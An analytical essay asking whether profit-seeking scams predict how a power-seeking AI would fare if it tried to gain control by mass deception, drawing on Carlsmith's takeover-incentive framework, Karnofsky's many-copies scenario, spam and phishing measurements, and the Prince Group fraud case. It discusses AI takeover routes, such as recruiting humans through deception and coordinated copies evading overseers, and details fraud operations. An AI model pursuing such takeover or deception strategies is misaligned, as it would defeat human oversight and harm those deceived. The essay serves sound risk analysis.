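# Whether profit-seeking scams are the wrong reference class for a power-seeking AI

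## The argument from scams and the objection to it

A power-seeking AI is an AI system that tries to gain control over people, resources or institutions against its overseers' wishes. Writers on AI risk discuss mass deception as one route to control, in which the system contacts millions of people, wins over some of them, and uses the money, labour and votes they give it to gain more. Human scammers and propagandists have long targeted audiences of that size. Their record is one way to estimate how an AI would fare, and the argument from scams draws a reassuring conclusion from it.

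1. Human scams and propaganda already reach vast numbers of people.
2. Some of those people always comply. They send money, pass on a false story or turn up at a rally.
3. No scammer or propagandist has turned this compliance into decisive power, meaning enough control over a state or the world that no other actor can reverse it.
4. An AI that contacted millions of people and deceived some of them would be doing the same thing.
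5. So the AI would probably not gain decisive power either.

On this argument, an AI would find willing helpers, perhaps very many, but helpers found in this way would not give it control. The argument covers only this route to control. An AI that broke into military computers or built new weapons could gain control even if the first three premises were true.

Premise 3 holds only on a narrow reading of "propagandist". Lenin and Hitler both ran large-scale propaganda, and both took control of a state. A defender of the argument can exclude them as party leaders, but would then need to explain why an AI is more like a scammer than a party leader.

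### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. Most cases belong to many such sets. Someone estimating the chance that a particular aircraft will crash could use the crash rate for all aircraft, for the same model or for the same airline, and would get a different number each time. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of this problem arise whether probability is defined as a frequency, logical support, a physical tendency or a personal degree of belief, so calling an estimate a judgement does not avoid it.

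Forecasters call an estimate an "outside view" when it starts from similar cases and ignores the details of the one at hand. In *The Outside View isn't magic*, Armstrong (2017) writes that this works best for project planning. People predict how long their own project will take as if everything will go perfectly, and comparing it with similar projects corrects the error. It helps that hardly anyone disputes which projects are comparable. When people do, Armstrong writes, the discussion often becomes "reference class tennis", in which the two sides argue over whether an example belongs in the class. The argument from scams can lead to the same kind of dispute. A sceptic about AI risk cites spam gangs, someone more worried cites the Bolsheviks, and the sceptic replies with all the revolutionary parties that came to nothing, but neither has given the other a reason to change their mind.

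### The objection

The objection to the argument from scams is that scammers and propagandists lack power for reasons that would not apply to an AI that wanted power. It consists of four claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

Scammers want money. A fraudster who has emptied a victim's account has achieved his goal and moves on to the next victim or retires. He doesn't need to turn victims into voters, officials or soldiers, whereas an agent that wanted power would use each success to pursue a larger one. But money buys influence, and a rich enough fraudster could buy plenty of it, so this distinction holds only if few fraudsters want to.

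Scammers and propagandists also plan only a short way ahead, are unwilling to wait long for results, and do not coordinate over long periods. Rival gangs compete for the same victims, and propagandists work towards the next vote or the end of a contract. Taking over a state usually requires an organisation that holds together for years before it produces results, and scammers and propagandists have little need for one.

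Scam operators also have good reason to stay small and keep moving, because a scam large enough to matter politically is large enough for prosecutors to notice. That reason does not apply to an AI, which cannot go to prison.

The remaining claim applies to propagandists, many of whom do care about politics. They want a particular result, such as the defeat of a candidate or the lifting of a sanction, and they stop when they get it or when the money runs out. Many work for a government or party that already has power and does not want its hired writers to gain any.

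### Why an AI might want power, and why it might not

All four claims contrast the scammer with an AI that wants power, can wait for it, coordinates with others and has little to fear from failure. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives the best-known case for expecting an AI like this, in six premises: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that behave as intended will be much harder to build than systems that merely look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the faulty systems will seek power over humans; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity as a whole has lost control; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. The argument relies heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents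 with very different goals all have some reason to acquire it.

Carlsmith later judged that this idea was still too vague, and in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) he listed what must be true before an AI would rationally attempt a takeover. Four conditions concern agency. The system must be able to plan, and its behaviour in the case at hand must come from that planning. It must carry out the plan it chose without drifting into some other priority, which people often fail to do when they resolve to go to the gym every day. It must also consider plans for takeover, which requires knowing enough about the world to see that such plans exist. Two more conditions concern goals. The system must care about some outcome in the world, and it must care about a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and the resulting power to be useful, since a system with five minutes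 to fetch a cup of coffee gains nothing from a plan that takes a year.

The last condition is that the incentives favour the attempt, and Carlsmith divides these into five factors. *S* is the value the system places on its best option that involves no takeover. *A*, ambition, is the value of having taken over. *I*, inhibition, is how much it dislikes the things it would have to do on the way. *p* is the chance of success, and *F* is how much it dislikes a failed attempt. In a simplified form, cruder than Carlsmith's own treatment, the system makes the attempt when

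*p* × (*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*) × *F* > *S*

The formula applies equally well to a human criminal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudster with no scruples values a quiet career in fraud at 10, control of a state at 1,000 and prison at −100, and that an attempt to seize the state has a one in twenty chance of success. The attempt is worth 50 − 95 = −45, so the fraudster sticks to fraud. Without the fear of prison, it is worth 50, which is more than fraud offers, so the same person tries. But *p* is still one in twenty, so nineteen in twenty such attempts still fail.

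Greed, fear of prosecution and narrow goals would explain why so few scammers have ever tried to take power, and people who never tried provide little evidence about whether someone who did try would succeed. The objection therefore weakens premise 3 as support for the conclusion, but it does not show that an AI that tried would succeed. Of the four claims, only the one about planning and coordination bears directly on *p*.

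An AI may also have something to fear, since its overseers can shut it down or retrain it, which for a system with plans is roughly comparable to prison. Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments for AI risk avoid this problem by assuming a system so capable that it can take over very easily and in many different ways, so it has little reason to consider failure. Such a system would have little need to deceive people en masse, and the record of scams would be of almost no use in predicting its behavior. The record is most relevant to weaker systems, which might have to work through large numbers of people, but the incentives of these systems are also the hardest to predict. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith expects AI developers to produce agents that meet the conditions on agency and goals, or come close, but finds the case for the incentives "much less clear". It is also uncertain how long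 a time horizon these agents would have. Helping a company grow over five years requires a fairly long one, but many other commercially useful tasks do not.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes further and doubts that anyone has shown that AI systems would seek power on the scale that the argument for AI risk requires. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument needs the third, but Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly supported the first. For example, more money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

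Thorstad applies the same reasoning to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved that under most ways of reshuffling the rewards among possible states, a state that leaves more options open gives an agent more power. Thorstad replies that how an agent would behave with reshuffled values is weak evidence of what it will do with the values it has. He also reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, refused on moral grounds when he asked whether it would give every living human tumours to cure cancer sooner. That is slight evidence, since a model's actions can differ from its answers, and the point about the bank is harder to answer.

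Even if Thorstad is right that there may never be a power-seeking AI, the argument from scams is unaffected, because it concerns how such a system would fare if it did seek power. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a possibility that is more relevant to the comparison. Capable AI systems might work to make Walmart profitable or to win an election for the Democratic party, planning shrewdly within that role but showing no interest in controlling everything else. Such systems would have narrow aims, as fraudsters and propagandists do, so scams might be a good reference class for them.

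### Generic bottlenecks

Someone who defends the argument from scams can accept all four claims about motive and circumstance and still say that the real obstacle is a generic bottleneck, one that limits anyone who relies on mass deception, whatever their goal. If generic bottlenecks explain the record of scams, they would limit an AI that strongly wants power just as they limit a spammer.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a version of this reply from a friend of its author. The friend held that the market for power is mostly efficient, meaning that others have usually taken any easy opportunity already. The friend also argued that people adapt. Unlike a server, which can be hacked from one minute to the next, a society notices that something odd is going on and pushes back. The post adds that adults seldom convert, because they already hold beliefs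 that resist replacement, and that religions have grown largely through births and conquest.

The author nevertheless thinks that an AI could gain power, since Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte did. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could also wait. It could back many human proxies and put more effort behind those who made progress. The author argues that such success is more than luck because open, calculated ambition for power is rare in the population and much less rare among dictators. This suggests that ambition helps, but measuring how much would require counting the ambitious people who failed, and the author grants that most do. Proxies also pose a problem, because one who has won control of a state has less reason to keep following instructions.

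Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, addresses the shortage of people. He estimated that if AI able to do roughly any remote worker's job arrives around 2036, the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. A human conspiracy has to find, pay and trust each new member, but copies of one system might avoid most of these difficulties. However, Karnofsky assumes that the systems coordinate against humanity and asks only what would happen then. Carlsmith considers coordination among AI systems with different values a neglected part of the subject, and notes that each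 would probably end up with a smaller share of the gains.

So the counter-reply works for only some bottlenecks. Copies of the AI could make up for a lack of staff, and perhaps reduce the mutual suspicion that breaks up human gangs. But copies alone would not make strangers easier to fool or officials easier to displace, and the officials may have AI systems of their own.

### Comparing cases

Armstrong avoids reference class tennis by finding a model that explains the outcomes. He uses Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a ministry rewards schools for test scores, the schools find ways to raise the scores without teaching the children more. This happens because the people who control the measure also gain by gaming it, so the rule breaks down where they don't. A central bank can target national output, for example, because no single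 factory gains enough from falsifying its sales to bother. We can explain this difference without deciding whether central banks and schools belong in the same reference class.

The objection to the argument from scams already contains the beginnings of such a model, since it attributes the failure to particular features. Each feature can be tested by looking at actors who worked on large numbers of people but lacked it. If greed explains the failure, a movement that sought political influence for its own sake should have got further than a spam gang. If fear of prosecution explains it, a fraud business with political protection, meaning that officials shelter it from the law, usually for payment, should also have got further. An organisation that persisted for decades tests the claim about planning and coordination, and a party that wanted the whole state tests the claim about narrow goals.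 "Further" here refers to a rough scale that runs from money, through access to officials and seats in a parliament, to control of a state. Where these actors stall at about the same point as ordinary scammers, a generic bottleneck is the better explanation, and the next question is whether it would stop any agent or only a human one.

Historical cases differ in several features at once. A movement without greed also tends to have patience and sincere believers, and an actor who takes over a state may have succeeded more because of a lost war or armed men than because of anything it told the public. Cases also become well known partly because of how they ended. If an actor lacked one of the features and still failed, removing that feature is not enough for success, and a case of success shows only that it was possible once, with whatever else that actor had.

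## What a spam network earned from 350 million messages

Email spam is the plainest form of mass outreach for money, and spammers fit the objection's description well. They want money, compete with one another and hide from prosecutors. For a long time nobody outside the trade knew what they earned. In early 2008 the press quoted an IBM security specialist who thought that spam from a single network, Storm, was making "millions and millions of dollars every day".

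*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured the response to Storm's spam by taking control of a small part of the network. Storm was a botnet, a large group of computers that criminals had infected and controlled remotely. A few master servers issued the spam text and address lists, thousands of worker machines sent the spam, and proxy machines between them carried orders down and delivery reports back up. Storm used any infected computer that accepted outside connections as a proxy, so the researchers infected eight machines of their own. As orders passed through these machines, the researchers replaced the links in the spam with links to harmless copies of the criminals' websites.

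The researchers followed one campaign for 26 days. It advertised an online pharmacy that mainly sold drugs such as Viagra. Two other campaigns told recipients that a friend had sent them an electronic postcard, and asked them to download and run a program to see it. The original program would have added their computer to the botnet, but the researchers replaced it with a version that only reported that someone had run it.

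| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcards (both campaigns) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | about 124 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 31.2 million |
| Reached an inbox | not measured | not measured |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 6,548 |
| Tried to buy, or ran the program | 28 | 541 |

The pharmacy campaign needed 12.4 million messages for each order. About three quarters of the messages never reached a mail server that would accept them, because the address was invalid or the server recognised the sender as a spammer. One in 7,900 accepted messages led to a visit, and one visitor in 376 tried to buy something.

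Nobody knows how many people saw the pharmacy's offer, because the researchers could not count the messages that reached an inbox or were opened. They had Storm send spam to their own test accounts as well. Hotmail let none of the pharmacy messages into the inbox, Gmail let in about 7 in 100,000, and a commercial filter at their university let in about 1 in 760. If that last filter had screened every pharmacy message, some 455,000 would have reached an inbox, and one in 43 of these would have led to a visit. The true proportion was probably lower, because many small mail providers hardly filtered at all. Still, people who saw the offer may have been much less wary than one order in 12.4 million messages suggests.

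The 28 shopping carts held goods worth $2,731.88. The researchers showed an error page at checkout, so they had to assume that each customer would have paid. They controlled about 1.5% of Storm's worker machines and estimated from that share that the whole pharmacy campaign could bring in $9,500 on an active day, or $3.5 million a year if it never paused. That would be decent revenue for a small business but far too little to buy a government, and part of it would go to the company behind the pharmacy. Hiring someone else to send the 350 million messages would have cost more than $25,000, roughly ten times the sales they produced, so Storm's operators were probably sending their own spam.

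The postcards asked visitors to run a program rather than pay, so they help separate the effect of asking for money from everything else. It took about 33,000 messages to attract one visitor for the pharmacy and 19,000 for the postcards. One in twelve postcard visitors ran the program, about thirty times the share of pharmacy visitors who tried to buy. So asking for money reduced the spammers' success rate by perhaps a factor of thirty, while filters and indifference reduced it by a factor of tens of thousands in both campaigns. Response rates by country support this. Countries that responded more to one kind of spam mostly responded more to the other, which Kanich and colleagues attribute to the quality of filtering and the experience of users.

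This is good evidence for a generic bottleneck, but it comes from only one botnet, and the researchers warn strongly against applying their rates elsewhere. The people who ran the program thought they were opening a postcard, so the compliance rate (the share of people contacted who do what they are asked) might be much lower for a request that took real effort.

### The banks behind the shops

A spammer who has found a customer still has to collect the money. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, gathered nearly a billion links from spam over three months of 2010 and traced the drugs, imitation watches and pirated software being advertised to 45 sales operations. Most were affiliate programmes, companies that run online shops and pay spammers a commission. The researchers attempted 120 purchases, of which 56 went through, and 49 of the products arrived. These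 shops were illegal in many of the countries they sold to, but they usually delivered something, so they are an imperfect example of a scam.

Each completed payment revealed the shop's bank, and three banks handled payment for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Domain registration was also concentrated, with one Russian company registering almost 40% of the advertised names, but it was not a bottleneck because a spammer who lost a name could buy another for under a dollar. Arranging a new bank took days or weeks, and few banks wanted this kind of customer. Over another four months of test purchases, the researchers found that many of the programmes had changed banks, but only one new bank had appeared.

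Trademark owners soon put this to use. They made test purchases to identify a shop's bank and complained to Visa, which warned the bank that it could be fined (Krebs on Security, 2012). In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes over two years and found that a determined campaign of this kind devastated card sales of counterfeit software. Pharmacies suffered less, although some closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment. A shop that lost its bank could also lose hundreds of thousands of dollars that the bank was holding to cover refunds. The shops' payment companies adapted, and McCoy (2016) describes systems that blocked suspected test purchases while letting real customers through.

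This obstacle comes from seeking money, and specifically from seeking payment for illegal goods. If an AI needed funds and earned them through ordinary remote work, as Karnofsky imagines, most banks would be happy to have it as a customer.

### Why fraudsters leave most victims alone

Storm's operators had no reason to talk to their customers. Many frauds do require a conversation with everyone who replies, and Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out how this affects the choice of victims. Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

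*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

Herley guesses that at most one person in 10,000 would fall for the familiar email about a fortune stuck in West Africa. At that rate, if each conversation took $20 worth of the fraudster's time, he would have to make about $200,000 from each victim to profit from pursuing everyone. If a language model held the conversations for two cents each, he would need about $200 from each victim.

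A fraudster without such help has to be selective, but he can't tell who is gullible. Herley argues that an absurd email solves this problem. People who find it ridiculous delete it without taking any of the fraudster's time, and the few who reply are unusually likely to pay. A more believable email would attract more victims, but also many people who take up hours of his time and then back out. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed, and that the crude ones may come from beginners who can't do better. That is a fair criticism of his explanation for the absurd emails, but even if he is wrong about them, fraudsters still face the trade-off between attracting more victims and wasting time on people who won't pay.

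The model gives the objection some support. In one of Herley's examples, 2,000 people in a population of 200 million would fall for a fraud, and each would bring in 100 times what it costs to approach one person. The fraudster is fairly good at spotting likely victims, yet he makes the most profit by approaching only 80 of the 2,000, because finding the rest would take too much effort spent on people who never pay. Herley assumes that the risk of arrest is negligible, so the fraudster stops there only to maximise profit. An agent that valued each recruit more highly, or could talk to people at no cost, would approach many more.

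In this example it could find at most 25 times as many victims, or 2,000 people in 200 million. More effort would find more of the people who are already gullible but wouldn't make anyone else gullible, although a more persuasive approach might. Mistakes would also still be risky, even if conversation took no effort. Someone who sees through a fraudulent email usually just deletes it, but someone who realises that an AI is trying to recruit them might tell its overseers.

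### Text-message phishing since 2023

The best recent figures come from phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords or card details. Fraudsters could rent a program called Magic Cat for a few hundred dollars a week. It ran fake websites for postal services, phone companies and the like, and its users texted out the links. Journalists at the Norwegian broadcaster NRK investigated it with the security firm Mnemonic. They posed as a new fraudster, took a four-week course in fraud and joined the criminals' chat groups (NRK, 2026).

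According to heise online's *Phishing network around "Darcula" exposed for scam text messages*, the links received 13 million clicks over seven months, and 884,000 people entered their card details. That is about one person for every fifteen clicks, far more than the share of Storm's visitors who tried to buy drugs and close to the share who ran the postcard program. We can't tell from these figures, which don't include the number of messages sent, whether people have become easier to reach.

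Thieves who stole a card number often also needed a security code to add the card to a phone's digital wallet and spend from it. Washinmura's *Norway Blocks 8.4 Million Scams in a Single Quarter* (2026) reports that 138,000 Norwegians clicked, 19,000 of them entered card details and 2,900 went on to supply the code. In New Zealand, by interest.co.nz's count, 59,000 people clicked and the thieves collected 10,755 valid cards, but only 1,410 with codes. In both countries, the thieves got a code for only about one card in seven. Even with a code, they still had to turn the card into cash. heise online's *Fraud with Apple gift cards* describes gangs in northern Europe that did this by buying gift cards, and reports that Norway has sentenced at least two people.

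The proceeds were also widely spread. Infosecurity Magazine's *Darcula Phishing as a Service Operation Snares 800,000+ Victims* reports that about 600 groups used the system, or roughly 1,500 cards per group. Magic Cat has since closed, but Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported that by August 2025 Mnemonic was linking a successor, Magic Mouse, to the theft of at least 650,000 cards a month, about five times Magic Cat's monthly average. The trade grew quickly despite losing its main tool, which fits the objection's picture of many small operators with little need for a lasting organisation.

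### What a power-seeker would need in place of a bank

A bank lets a spammer combine small payments from strangers all over the world into a sum he can spend on anything. A power-seeker would need a similar way to combine small acts of compliance into control. Elections combine votes in this way, and parties and companies combine labour.

In one respect, this step is easier for a power-seeking AI than for a spammer. People don't need a card network to pass on a false story or attend a rally, so no single company can cut the AI off. Storm didn't need a bank to grow, either. Kanich and colleagues estimated that the postcard campaigns could add between 3,500 and 8,500 computers to the botnet each day, and those computers could then send more spam.

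In other respects it is much narrower. Money is worth the same wherever it comes from, but votes count only in one country and on one day. The pharmacy campaign targeted 214 million addresses and found 28 customers, or one in 7.6 million. In a country with 50 million email users, the same rate would yield six or seven people. The postcard rate would yield about 240. Getting every message past the filters might multiply that by several hundred. That would be enough to swing a close election if they all voted as told, but voting as a stranger asks is a much bigger favour than opening a postcard.

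Power also requires people to comply more than once. A spammer needs a customer to pay only once, while a party worker or a corrupt official is useful only if they keep cooperating. The phishing figures show how quickly numbers can fall when a second request follows the first. If only one person in seven went along with each new request, one in 343 would be left after three requests. The real decline would probably be slower, since people who have agreed twice are more likely than most to agree again, and the thieves may never have asked some of the people whose codes they didn't get.

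## Prince Group, a scam business with political protection

Some frauds get the same victim to comply repeatedly. In romance-baiting, which US prosecutors call "pig-butchering", the fraudster messages a stranger, often pretending to have the wrong number, and builds a close relationship over weeks or months. He then steers the victim into a fake investment. The victim's account appears to grow, and small withdrawals go through, so the victim sends more. When the victim asks for a large sum back, the fraudster invents taxes and fees, and eventually stops replying.

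In October 2025 US prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, founder and chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, over large-scale scams of this kind. If the prosecutors are right, his organisation held together for about ten years and officials in more than one country protected it from the law, which makes it a counterexample to two of the objection's claims. Chen denies all the charges, according to Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026).

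### What the prosecutors allege

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025), Chen had chaired Prince Group since about 2015, and it operated more than 100 businesses in over thirty countries. The group publicly developed property and ran a bank, but prosecutors allege that Chen and his executives also secretly built and operated at least ten scam compounds in Cambodia. A scam compound is a guarded site where many workers, often trafficked, run scams under one management. Workers in these compounds lived in dormitories behind high walls and barbed wire. Chen allegedly approved the beating of someone who had "caused trouble" but said not to kill them.

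The executives wanted to reach as many people as possible. In 2018 one of them helped buy millions of phone numbers and account passwords from an illegal online marketplace. Chen kept documents about two "phone farms", where 1,250 phones controlled 76,000 social media accounts. Staff had written guidance not to choose pictures of women who looked "too beautiful", since these might reveal that an account was fake. A ledger for one compound listed each team's fraud, such as loans for Vietnamese victims or share tips for Chinese ones.

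The group's earnings from this are uncertain. An executive boasted in 2022 that it had earned over $30 million a day in 2018 from romance-baiting and related crimes. That would come to about $11 billion a year, and each day's earnings would be some 3,000 times what Storm's whole pharmacy campaign might have taken on an active day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint in Rem* (2025), a civil suit to confiscate bitcoin, gives estimates of $12.5 billion to $19 billion a year for Cambodia's entire scam industry, so the executive may well have been exaggerating.

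Between May 2021 and August 2022, a local network in Brooklyn allegedly laundered more than $18 million from over 250 victims, roughly $70,000 each. The average order at Storm's pharmacy was about $98. Scammers can evidently get far more money from one person through long conversations than through a mass email, but we can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many people the workers contacted.

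The civil suit concerns 127,271 bitcoin, worth about $15 billion when prosecutors filed the suit. They allege that Chen personally held the keys to the 25 addresses where the coins had been stored. The $15 billion is a poor measure of what the scams earned. The same coins were worth about $3.5 billion in December 2020, and the increase since then comes from the rise in bitcoin's price. The FBI also traced much of the funding of these addresses to bitcoin mining, which produces new coins legally. Prosecutors say that stolen money paid for the mining, and quote Chen as boasting that "the profit is considerable because there is no cost".

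### Scammers who coordinate

If this account is accurate, the claim that scammers plan only for the short term is wrong about Prince Group. The individual frauds were fairly quick, but the business behind them needed years of investment, including in walled compounds, a bank and one of the world's largest bitcoin mines.

Keeping Prince Group together took constant effort. In July 2024 an executive told Chen that a member of the finance staff had run off with company money, and offered to mobilise "both the mafia and government" to find him. Copies of one AI system might need less policing to keep them working together.

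Prince Group is unusual mainly in its size. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a study for the research organisation Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, covers scam centres in four regions. Some were small operations in Colombian prisons or rented flats, but many belonged to larger networks that transnational syndicates oversee. Rival operators seldom clashed, except over payment channels and money laundering. Amerhauser and Goodwin think this may be because there are still plenty of victims for everyone, in which case the lack of conflict may not last.

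The industry is also very large. Prosecutors cite an estimate of more than 350,000 workers in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025) cites an expert group's estimate that romance-baiting brought in $63.9 billion worldwide in 2023. ABC News' *Cambodia says it has dismantled scam compounds* (2026) reports a UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimate of $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in losses to cyberscams in 2025. The two dollar figures don't show how fast the industry grew, because one measures revenue and the other measures losses. But at this scale, a shortage of money or staff can't explain why nobody in the industry has taken over a state.

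### How the protection worked and how it ended

Chen had served as an adviser to Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, and to his father and predecessor, Hun Sen, according to the German broadcaster DW. His advisory role does not prove that either man protected him, and Cambodia has long denied that senior officials are complicit in the scam industry.

In its indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice makes more specific allegations of bribery. It describes an executive in charge of "risk control" who monitored investigations and bargained with foreign police, and it says bribed officials warned the group of raids. Chen allegedly kept a ledger of hundreds of millions of dollars in repayments to associates for bribes and luxury goods. One entry was a yacht worth more than $3 million for a senior foreign government official. Chen bought another official watches worth millions of dollars, and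 in 2020 that official helped him get a diplomatic passport, which he later used to enter the United States. Prosecutors do not name these two officials or their countries, but they allege dealings with China's police and its state security ministry.

Amerhauser and Goodwin find that this kind of protection matters across the whole industry. Scam centres appear to thrive where corruption goes beyond small bribes to high-level political protection. Large compounds depend on that protection because a walled site with hundreds of captive workers is hard to hide or move, whereas a few fraudsters in a flat can move when the police arrive.

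Chen's protection ended quickly. US prosecutors unsealed the indictment on 14 October 2025, the same day the United States and Britain announced sanctions. In December a royal decree revoked his Cambodian citizenship. On 7 January 2026 Cambodia's interior ministry announced that it had arrested him at Beijing's request, according to Caixin Global's *The Downfall of the Cyber Kingpin Behind the $15 Billion Bitcoin Seizure* (2026). Cambodia then sent him to China, where he was born. It is unclear whether American or Chinese pressure mattered more.

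*China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Chinese authorities formally arrested Chen on 6 July. Prosecutors dropped a charge of concealing criminal proceeds and added charges of copyright infringement and intentional injury. The injury charge can carry the death penalty. Cambodia had also extradited Liu Ren, an alleged top associate of Chen, in June.

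Chen is contesting the US government's civil forfeiture suit over the bitcoin. His lawyers asked the court in March 2026 to dismiss it, arguing that many of the allegations are false and that the government has not linked the coins to a crime. Prosecutors answered that he has no standing in the case. A government victory would not establish that Chen is guilty, because civil forfeiture requires no conviction. Mondaq's *Byteing Back* explains that the government need only show that the property is more likely than not linked to a crime.

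### The risk of prosecution

Any figure for the share of online fraudsters who are caught depends on a guess about how many there are. Cambodia's recent crackdown gives a rough idea for one country. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the authorities sent 2,773 suspects to court and deported 21,100 foreigners, according to *Breaking the Chain* (2026), a report by the state news agency Agence Kampuchea Presse. Officials also said that more than 210,000 suspected foreign scammers had left voluntarily, according to DW. That is about 76 voluntary departures for each suspect sent to court, in the country's toughest campaign yet against the industry. The ratio overstates how many criminals got away, since many of those who left were probably trafficking victims.

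Scammers also face little risk on the victims' side. Victims of cryptocurrency scams have struggled to get police even to start tracing their money, according to Asia Times.

The crackdown did eventually close buildings. *Crackdown in Cambodia, but scams live on* (Franceschini and Li, 2025) reported that the first month brought 3,000 arrests but left the large operators untouched. By June 2026, entire floors of luxury towers stood empty after police raids, according to *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions* (Mahtani, 2026). In September, Hun Manet declared that Cambodia had dismantled every large compound, and outside experts agreed that most of them appeared to have shut.

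The exact extent of the crackdown is hard to check. The government has not published a full list of the sites it raided, according to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026), and its totals disagree. One official count was just over 400 closed operations by 22 June, while another was 737 by the end of that month.

Mark Taylor, a former head of an anti-trafficking programme in Cambodia, told the Associated Press that the government had done comparatively little to break up the criminal organisations or punish the business and political elites who profited from them. Hun Manet himself said the syndicates were trying to split into smaller operations. This may be easy, because scam centres are cheap to set up and simple to move, according to Amerhauser and Goodwin.

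This is mixed evidence for the objection. Fear of prosecution did not keep Prince Group small, so it can't explain why the group's alleged leaders stopped at making money. But the group's size did eventually lead two powerful governments to act against it, as we would expect if the objection were right. The state was able to empty most of the large compounds within about a year, so it could presumably have done so earlier, which suggests that the compounds had survived because officials tolerated them.

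### Would a profit-seeker take power if it were cheap?

A defender of the argument from scams can use Chen's wealth to answer the objection. Power protects profit, since a fraudster who controlled the state would not have to pay for warnings of police raids or worry about extradition. So even someone who cared only about money would take power if it were easy. Rich fraudsters have not taken it, so it is probably hard, and if it is, an AI would face the same obstacle.

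This is a good argument, and Chen's arrest makes it better. Bribes did not save him, whereas a ruler of Cambodia would not have extradited himself. But the conclusion depends on what "cheap" means, and Carlsmith's condition for attempting a takeover helps to make this precise. Rearranged, it says that an agent should make the attempt only when

*p* > (*S* + *F*) / (*A* − *I* + *F*)

where *p* is again the chance of success, *S* the best alternative, *F* the cost of failure, *A* ambition and *I* inhibition. The small-time fraudster of the earlier example, with *S* = 10, *F* = 100, *A* = 1,000 and no scruples, should try if the chance of success is above 110/1,100, or 10%.

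Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the fraudster has grown rich and bought protection, so that *S* is 300. If he still valued control of the state at 1,000, he would need about a 36% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile. But someone who wants only money may see little benefit in running a government when he already lives in luxury. If he values control at 400, he needs an 80% chance. His failure to try would then show only that he thought his chance was below 80%, whether 70% or one in a thousand.

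So the restraint of a rich, protected criminal is weaker evidence that taking power is hard than it first appears. It rules out power being very easy to take, but an AI that valued power far more than its alternatives might attempt a takeover at odds that no comfortable fraudster would accept. The defender would have a stronger argument from the number of rich fraudsters. If there have been hundreds, some were probably vain or ambitious enough to want office for its own sake, and if all of them judged it out of reach, that would be better evidence that taking power is hard.

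Chen's alleged spending fits a man with little interest in ruling. Prosecutors list yachts, private jets, holiday homes and a Picasso. They describe bribes to protect the business, but do not accuse him of financing a political party or a coup.

The bitcoin is weaker evidence. Billions of dollars' worth sat unspent, but for most of that time Chen could not have spent it, so this does little to show that he had no use for the money. Somebody took the coins in December 2020 from LuBian, a mining operation that prosecutors connect with him, and they lay untouched until 2024. The US government has declined to explain how it came to hold them.

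A rich criminal can also stop, unlike someone who needs ever more power, but Chen apparently did not. Prosecutors say the alleged conspiracy lasted until October 2025, long after he had amassed a fortune. He may have carried on because he lost the coins, or he may just have wanted more money. Either way, he seems to have had a goal that he never finished pursuing, and he pursued it for years without turning to politics.

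### Buying protection and replacing rulers

Protection is cheap because officials give up little by selling it. An official who reveals the date of a raid keeps his job and can sell the next date too. The yacht in Chen's ledger cost little more than two hours of the income his executive boasted of. Each deal is also useful on its own, so a fraudster can start with one policeman and add a minister later.

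Replacing the rulers differs from buying a tip-off because soldiers, police and party officials would have to change sides at about the same time, and each of them would risk prison or death if the others held back. The officials a fraudster already bribes would be among the hardest to persuade, because he bribes them for the positions they hold under the current rulers. If he tried to recruit them for a coup, they would have an excellent reason to report him. Having enough money for a thousand tip-offs therefore doesn't mean he can buy control of the government bit by bit.

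Prince Group's victims could not have helped it gain power either. The ledger lists teams targeting people in Vietnam, China, Taiwan, Russia, Europe and America, but none targeting Cambodians. This may have made protection easier to buy, since rulers can tolerate a business that robs foreigners more easily than one that robs their own citizens. But it also meant that the deception produced only money, because people who had sent $70,000 to a stranger had no vote in Cambodia and no influence over its army.

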